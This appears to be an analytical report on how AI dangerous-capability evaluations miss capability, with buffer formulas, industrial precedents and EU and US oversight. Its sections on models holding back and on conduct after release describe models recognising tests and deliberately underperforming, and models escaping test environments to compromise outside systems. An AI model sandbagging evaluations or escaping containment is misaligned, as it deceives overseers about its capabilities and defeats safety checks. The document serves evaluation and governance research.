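In practice, outside teams often change the test as well. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the version of the Virology Capabilities Test that OpenAI used, in which the model picks one answer. On SecureBio's harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI's version had hidden the improvement from o1 to o3, perhaps because it was close to saturation.

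Limited access to a model can also limit what a second team finds. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, so refusals could lower the scores. Testing only the version without safeguards doesn't fully solve this, because the training that removes refusals sometimes seems to lower a model's scores.

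### Conduct after release

After release, many more people use a model, in ways that testers didn't think of. One confirmed case of a model doing something its developer had ruled out establishes a false negative. A lack of such cases is weaker evidence, because few users want to cause a catastrophe, filters stop some of those who do, and successful attackers have reason to stay quiet. METR counted the lack of public reports about Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's favour, but the capability in question was automating a whole research field, which would be harder to hide than helping one person plan an attack.

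Accidents during testing can provide similar evidence. Finke and colleagues note that recent models have escaped from isolated test environments and compromised other organisations' live systems. After such an incident, a developer that had ruled out attacks on real systems would have to withdraw that finding, whatever the model's test score.

A developer can also set a larger buffer for its next model based on evidence from real use. Davidson and colleagues suggest that good monitoring could reduce the need for a buffer, if the developer can respond to dangerous improvements before they do harm.

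### When a model holds back

Most of these methods work best if the misses are accidental. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly can undermine several of them. Its score may stay flat as the computing budget rises, as if it had reached a real plateau. Comparing two teams' results may also fail to reveal the misses. In the example with 50 solvable tasks, the model might be able to solve 100 but deliberately fail the same 50 for both teams, and the comparison would still give an estimate of 50.

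According to Taylor and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2025 that frontier models could recognise tests, behave differently in them and imitate weaker models. Later, GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to. None of these results shows how often models hold back unprompted.

Models can also underperform by accident. An attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide it, or training a model not to refuse might lead it to give poor answers instead of openly refusing. A model that detects signs of a test might also respond more cautiously than usual, which would lower its score even without deliberate concealment.

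Training on correct answers is the most promising remedy so far, but the evidence comes from models that researchers built to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags to protect its own goals. A sensitivity of 90% measured on these purpose-built models could therefore overstate the sensitivity for a model that actively resists elicitation.

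### What works in each domain

Misses are easiest to measure in the cyber domain because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Evaluators can therefore test extrapolations over many attempts and reward a control for correct solutions.

It is harder to tell whether a model discovered a flaw itself. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out that cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up known flaws but makes the test less like a real attack. They also warn that an overly strict test may lose people's trust, which would matter once a real danger appeared.

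For autonomy, developers can compare test results with real work. If a test indicates that a model can't manage a certain kind of project, but staff records show that it regularly does, the test has missed a capability. To make this comparison, developers need careful records of how much people helped the model. Training on correct examples takes a lot of human work here, because people have to complete the long tasks first.

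In biology, positive controls can show how much hidden knowledge a written test recovers, and trials can compare that knowledge with performance in harmless laboratory work. Nobody can test how well performance in harmless work predicts success with a weapon. Even if a test recovered 95% of a model's knowledge of virology, its sensitivity to the threat would depend on how well that knowledge predicts success with a weapon, which only experts can estimate.

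### What developers disclose

Outsiders can estimate how much a test misses only if developers describe it well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the test's design and scoring, elicitation, results, human comparisons and interpretation. A report on a poor test can still meet the standard if it shows readers how the test worked.

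Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best-described test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or stated what results would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

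The companies' policies are also uneven. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 policies on 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54%. Four of the criteria bear directly on missed capability:

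| What the policy should cover | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Thorough elicitation** | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five scored 0% |
| **Regular testing** | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| **Improvements made after the main training** | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| **Outsiders repeating the tests** | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | None scored above 25% |

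These scores rate companies' written policies, not their practice. OpenAI scored 90% for its policy on elicitation, yet its o3 report from the same month lacked full elicitation details. Anthropic scored 100% for an older policy that included a compute interval, which the company has since dropped. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

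### The minimum data an outsider needs

To estimate an effective trigger level, an outsider needs the threshold, the gap and the buffer on the same scale, as well as the test's error and any delay before safeguards take effect. STREAM asks for some of this:

| Data | What it helps to estimate | Does STREAM ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected score of a model at the threshold, and the alert score** | The buffer | Partly: results that would rule a capability in or out |
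| **Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, attempts and token limit** | Likely causes of a gap | Yes |
| **Scores at several levels of effort** | Whether more effort would reveal more | Partly: results under alternative conditions |
| **Number of positive controls and the share of hidden ability recovered** | The size of the gap | No |
| **Number of tasks and runs, with the uncertainty** | The test's error | Yes |
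| **How many runs involved refusals, cheating or broken tools, and how they were scored** | Errors that raise or lower the score | Not as a separate item |
| **Confidence required for a rule-out, and the rule for doubtful results** | How the developer handles doubt | Partly: conditions that would overturn the conclusion |
| **Dates of the test, the decision, the safeguards and the next test** | Delays | Partly: time allowed for interpreting results |

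The data on the gap matter most. In the invented biology test at the start, the threshold is 70 and the alarm is set at 60, but the gap of 13 points puts the trigger level at 73. An outsider who knew only the threshold and the alarm might assume that the safeguards take effect at a true capability of 60. If positive controls showed only that the gap was between 8 and 18 points, the trigger level would be between 68 and 78, and the outsider still could not tell whether the alarm would go off before or after a model reached the threshold.

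Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive information to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report.

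## How could strictness be made equal across domains?

A developer could make its thresholds equally strict by accepting the same chance of missing a model that has reached the threshold in every domain. It would choose an acceptable miss rate, such as 5%, and set each domain's safety buffer to achieve it. The buffers would differ because tests miss more capability in some domains than in others.

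### Calculating the buffers

In the basic formula, a test misses a model at the threshold T with probability Φ((g − b)/s), where g is the gap, b the buffer and s the test's error. That leaves out the time between tests. Suppose a developer tests every d months while its models keep improving. When they reach the threshold, the latest test could be almost d months old, and the models' true capability was then only about T − d. The probability that this test missed the danger is

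Φ((g + d − b)/s)

This equals 5% when the fraction is −1.645, which gives a buffer of

b = g + d + 1.645s

The buffer therefore has to cover the capability the test misses, the progress between tests, and random error in the test result. The table applies this to the invented example, assuming a test every three months and a random error of three months. All figures except the miss rates are in months of frontier progress.

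| | Gap | Test interval | Allowance for error | Buffer needed | Original buffer | Miss rate with original buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 3 | 3 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 6 | 50% |
| **Cyber** | 9 | 3 | 4.9 | 16.9 | 6 | 98% |
| **Autonomy** | 2 | 3 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 0 | 95% |

These miss rates are higher than the earlier ones (16%, 84% and 75%) because they are for the worst case, in which the last test took place three months before the models reached the threshold. With the new buffers, the miss rate in this case is 5% in every domain. If models are equally likely to reach the threshold at any point between two tests, the average miss rate is about 2%.

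A stricter target lengthens every buffer by the same amount. Reducing the miss rate to 1% adds two months in each domain, so the differences between the buffers still come entirely from the gaps.

With the new buffers, each alarm sounds on average when a model's true capability is 7.9 months below the threshold. The two domains match because the cyber buffer is six months larger than the biology buffer, and the cyber test understates capability by six months more. Better elicitation would therefore allow a smaller buffer without changing when the safeguards take effect. More frequent or less noisy tests would bring the alarm closer to the threshold.

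If the tests in one domain are noisier, its alarm has to sound earlier to achieve the same miss rate. Suppose the error in biology were six months instead of three. Biology would need a buffer of 15.9 months, and its alarm would sound 12.9 months early on average. The tests in both domains would miss 5% of models in the worst case, but biologists would face restrictions five months sooner than programmers, relative to each domain's threshold.

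The formula also treats the gap as known exactly. If a developer's estimate of the gap has its own standard error, u, independent of the test's error, the developer should replace s with √(s² + u²). A developer that knows less about its tests would therefore need a larger buffer. If the estimate for cyber were nine months with a standard error of four months, the buffer would rise from 16.9 to 20.2 months.

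### Three precedents

Manufacturers face a similar problem when they check a part with an imperfect instrument. The standard guidance is *The Role of Measurement Uncertainty in Conformity Assessment* (2012), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international measurement and standards bodies. It describes a *guard band*, a strip just inside the permitted limit. Inspectors accept a part only if its measurement falls short of the strip. A common width is two standard uncertainties. A part measured exactly at the strip's inner edge then has about a 2% chance of being over the limit.

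A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings above about 107 km/h. This guard band works like a proof rule, while the manufacturer's works like a precautionary one.

Guard bands correspond to only one part of the buffer, the allowance for error. Laboratories can correct an instrument's bias by measuring objects of known size, but AI evaluators have few positive controls for measuring the elicitation gap. A steel part also stays the same size between inspections, while an AI system's capabilities can change between evaluations.

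Toxicologists allow for more kinds of uncertainty. In a 2002 review of how it sets safe doses, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes a method that starts with the highest dose at which a study found no harm, usually in animals. Staff divide this dose by up to 10 because humans may be more sensitive than animals, and by up to 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. They can add further factors if the study was short, if even its lowest dose did harm, or if important studies are missing.

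Suppose 30 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day does no harm to rats. With good data, the combined factor might be 100, which would give a limit of 0.3 milligrams. If the only study was short and nobody had tested for effects on reproduction, extra factors of 10 and 3 would reduce the limit to 0.01 milligrams. The chemical may be no more dangerous, but the limit is 30 times stricter because less is known. The review advises against a combined factor above 3,000, and against setting any limit if four or more of these uncertainties need the full factor of 10.

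An AI developer could add three months to a buffer if it had no positive controls, and three more if no outside team had repeated the tests. If too much evidence were missing, the developer would not be allowed to rule out the capability at all. These rules would give it a reason to collect the evidence.

However, the toxicologists' factors are partly conventions. Scientists can check them using chemicals that have data from both animals and people, but nobody has equivalent data for AI tests. The factors also aren't chosen to give the same probability of harm in every case, so two limits set with the same combined factor may not be equally safe.

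Structural engineers come closest to the equal-miss buffer. The European standard EN 1990 (2002) recommends that ordinary buildings have at most about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over 50 years. To meet this limit, designers typically multiply a structure's own weight by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people and furniture, by 1.5. Variable loads get a larger factor because they are harder to predict, just as cyber gets a larger buffer in the invented example.

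Even structural engineers did not set the same reliability target for every hazard. In a 1980 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues calculated how reliable existing designs were and used the results to choose targets for new ones. Under these targets, a structural member has about a 0.13% chance of failure under ordinary loads, 0.6% with wind and 4% with earthquakes. The team stayed close to existing practice, which years of experience had shown to be broadly acceptable.

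Engineers can draw on strength tests on steel, decades of wind and snow records, and investigations of collapsed buildings. Nobody has a comparable record of how many AI models have crossed a capability threshold unnoticed, and developers can't wait for catastrophes to provide one, because the thresholds are meant to prevent them. Even with all the engineering data, EN 1990 cautions that the calculated probability of failure may not match how often structures actually fail, which depends heavily on human error. A calculated miss rate for an AI test deserves less trust, because the data are poorer and a model may deliberately hide what it can do.

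### Equal procedure instead of equal outcomes

Developers could instead follow the same procedure in every domain. They would match the likely attacker's elicitation effort to the same degree, test at the same interval and apply the same rule to doubtful results. An auditor could check all of this from records, without knowing how much capability the tests miss.

The European Union already has a rule of this kind for elicitation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires developers that sign it to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also test with tools and software like those the model will have in normal use.

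It is harder to tell whether two domains have received equal effort. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with this rule. One entry lists flexible token limits for cyber tests and results from five attempts for some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There is no obvious way to tell which is closer to what an attacker would do. A common method for measuring the effect of extra effort would help, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is an attempt at one.

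Even an equal procedure can produce unequal outcomes. Suppose a developer's testers spend a tenth as much as the likely attacker in each domain, and this leaves the same gaps as in the invented example: three months in biology, nine in cyber and two in autonomy. The developer tests every three months and uses a buffer of 10.9 months in all three domains. In the worst case, it will miss 5% of models at the biology threshold, 64% at the cyber threshold and 2% at the autonomy threshold.

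McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that real tests also differ in this way. Testers whose computing budgets fell equally far short of an attacker's would have missed much more capability on an exam of expert knowledge than on a software benchmark.

Using the same procedure in every domain therefore works better as a minimum than as a target. Developers can do this now, even for novel biological weapons, where nobody can measure the gap well. Equal outcomes may require quite different procedures, such as a larger buffer or more elicitation in domains where positive controls or retests show that tests miss more.

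### Objections to a common miss rate

Critics could object that capability has no common scale. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, illustrates the problem. In cyber, a model reaches the threshold if it can solve half the challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. In AI research, one of two ways to reach the threshold is to complete half of all eight-hour machine learning projects. METR found no such unit for biology. It presumes that a model has reached the threshold if its test scores are similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. The developers of those models had only been unable to rule out the capability, so the same uncertainty applies to any later model judged by this comparison.

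Developers can set the same miss rate in every domain without putting the tests on a common scale, because a probability has no unit. In each domain, the developer only has to measure the gap, the rate of progress and the error on a single test. If models gain two points a month on a biology test, a gap, interval and error of three months each equal six points. The buffer is 6 + 6 + 1.645 × 6, or about 22 points. The developer needs to convert points to months only to compare that buffer with the one in cyber.

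Another possible common scale is the risk of catastrophe. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, proposed that companies set separate limits for risks such as biological and cyber misuse, based on what other industries tolerate. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the maximum risk those industries tolerate ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested a limit in that range for a company's upper threshold and one a hundred times lower for the threshold below. This would make the thresholds equal in expected harm, which is a different goal from making them equally reliable. It would also require converting test scores into annual risks, which they noted would be difficult for the pass mark Anthropic then used for autonomy.

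In practice, the gap also changes with each model. Suppose a developer measured a cyber gap of six months on last year's models and set a buffer of 13.9 months. If the gap has since grown to nine months, the worst-case miss rate has risen from 5% to 26%. The developer can reduce this problem by measuring the gap again for each generation and allowing for expected growth in between. It can also record how much capability each past test turned out to have missed. After enough models, this record would partly make up for the missing failure data, though it would include only the misses that somebody eventually discovered.

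Larger buffers also cause more false alarms. With the buffers in the table, a model six months short of the threshold sets off the alarm 74% of the time in each domain. Biologists and security researchers could needlessly lose useful help for months. The best remedy is better testing. If the developer tested every month and halved the error, the same model would set off the alarm about 5% of the time, and the worst-case miss rate would stay at 5%.

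A developer could also respond to an alarm with deeper tests instead of immediate safeguards, much as OpenAI does. But the deeper tests can miss the capability too. If each stage independently misses 5% of dangerous models, the two together miss almost 10%. To keep the total at 5%, each stage could miss only about 2.5%. The 5% target has to apply to the whole process, including any staff decision to overrule an alarm.

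The developers who estimate the gap also benefit if the estimate is low. If a company claimed a cyber gap of 4.5 months when the real gap was nine, its buffer would be 12.4 months instead of 16.9, and its worst-case miss rate would be 44%. One solution, similar to the EPA's, is to assume a large gap unless the developer can show that it is smaller. A developer that wanted a smaller buffer would then have to pay for good positive controls, which an outsider could check.

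External evaluators need to be competent and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on these two conditions. Under the EU Code, evaluators need experience testing models and significant expertise in the relevant risk. If a developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified, it may go ahead without an external evaluator, but it must account for the extra uncertainty. In the formula, that would mean a larger u, so a shortage of biologists who can test models would make the biology threshold stricter.

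Finally, a buffer of "10.9 months" suggests more precision than anyone has. If the cyber gap could be anywhere from 5 to 15 months, the buffer could be anywhere from 12.9 to 22.9 months. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are limited. A developer could apply this by publishing the whole range and using the upper end. If one domain's gap is three times another's, even rough estimates would be enough to show that equal buffers are wrong.

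Some failures don't follow a bell curve, which is a more serious problem. Suppose 4% of evaluations fail completely, perhaps because the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Keeping the total miss rate at 5% would then require the other evaluations to miss only about 1% of the time, which would increase the biology buffer from 10.9 to 12.9 months. If 5% of evaluations failed completely, no buffer would be large enough. A developer that can't rule out deliberate underperformance therefore can't guarantee a 5% miss rate by changing the buffer alone.

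### Who could require it?

The strongest existing means of making strictness more equal is in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. The Code of Practice offers one voluntary way to comply, and most of its relevant requirements are in its safety and security chapter. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

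Developers that sign the Code must include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The examples given for two of them closely match the terms of the formula:

| Area | Examples in the Code | Part of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sources of risk** | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" | Progress between tests, d |
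| **Risk assessments** | "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments" | The gap, g, and the uncertainty, s and u |
| **Safeguards** | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | None |

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, set a target miss rate or require equal margins for different risks. A company could use a large margin for biology and a small one for cyber if it argued that both were appropriate. The margin also applies to the overall risk, so a developer could rely on strong safeguards to compensate for weak tests. If those tests detected a capability late, the delay could go unnoticed because nobody would know that the safeguards were keeping the risk down.

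However, Samwald and colleagues require developers to report the details of their margins to the AI Office before they put a model on the market. Developers must also explain how testers elicited the model's capabilities and what foreseeable conditions would undermine the developer's reasoning. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. With this information, the office could estimate the effective trigger level in each domain and ask a company to explain any large differences, without needing a new law.

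The Code could still allow unequal strictness through the lighter tests that developers run between full assessments. Developers choose when to run these tests, for example based on elapsed time or training compute. The tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation, so they may leave a larger gap between measured and actual capability than the full assessment does.

The other is an exemption from independent external evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks, apart from minor differences. If a benchmark is saturated, a much more capable model could qualify. The Code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide margin for error, and by ruling out the exemption if there are other reasonable grounds for concern. But the risk is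 greater in domains with no hard tests left.

Companies have so far described their margins in general terms. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its framework under the Code. The only example in that passage is its precautionary rule for doubtful results, which doesn't specify the margin's size.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the requirements leave developers considerable discretion. Biological evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena sees a similar problem across all domains, in that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose definitions it has little control over. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as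 a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Companies would have to disclose their choices but could still make different ones, so unequal strictness would become visible but would not be removed.

Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company, could see tests that the company left out of its report, ask for a larger token budget while the model was still available, and check whether staff had dismissed an alarm. They could also run the same positive controls at several companies to compare the companies' gaps directly. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on such evaluations, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, but neither step gives evaluators the power to set a buffer.

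Evaluators also need enough time and access. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also calls for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. These conditions would shrink the gap, but some domains would still be tested less thoroughly in the same amount of time, since 20 business days may be enough to attack a browser thousands of times but not to run an eight-week laboratory trial.

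In the United States, companies are still setting their own standards. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the underlying accord binding.

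These standards could include a common miss rate, but the published deadlines don't require one. A more modest standard would require each company to record the gap, test interval, error and buffer for every threshold. An auditor could then check whether the buffer was at least as large as the formula requires, even if the company did not publish the figures. However, if six companies each wrote their own standard, one could treat its own domains equally and still be much laxer than the others.
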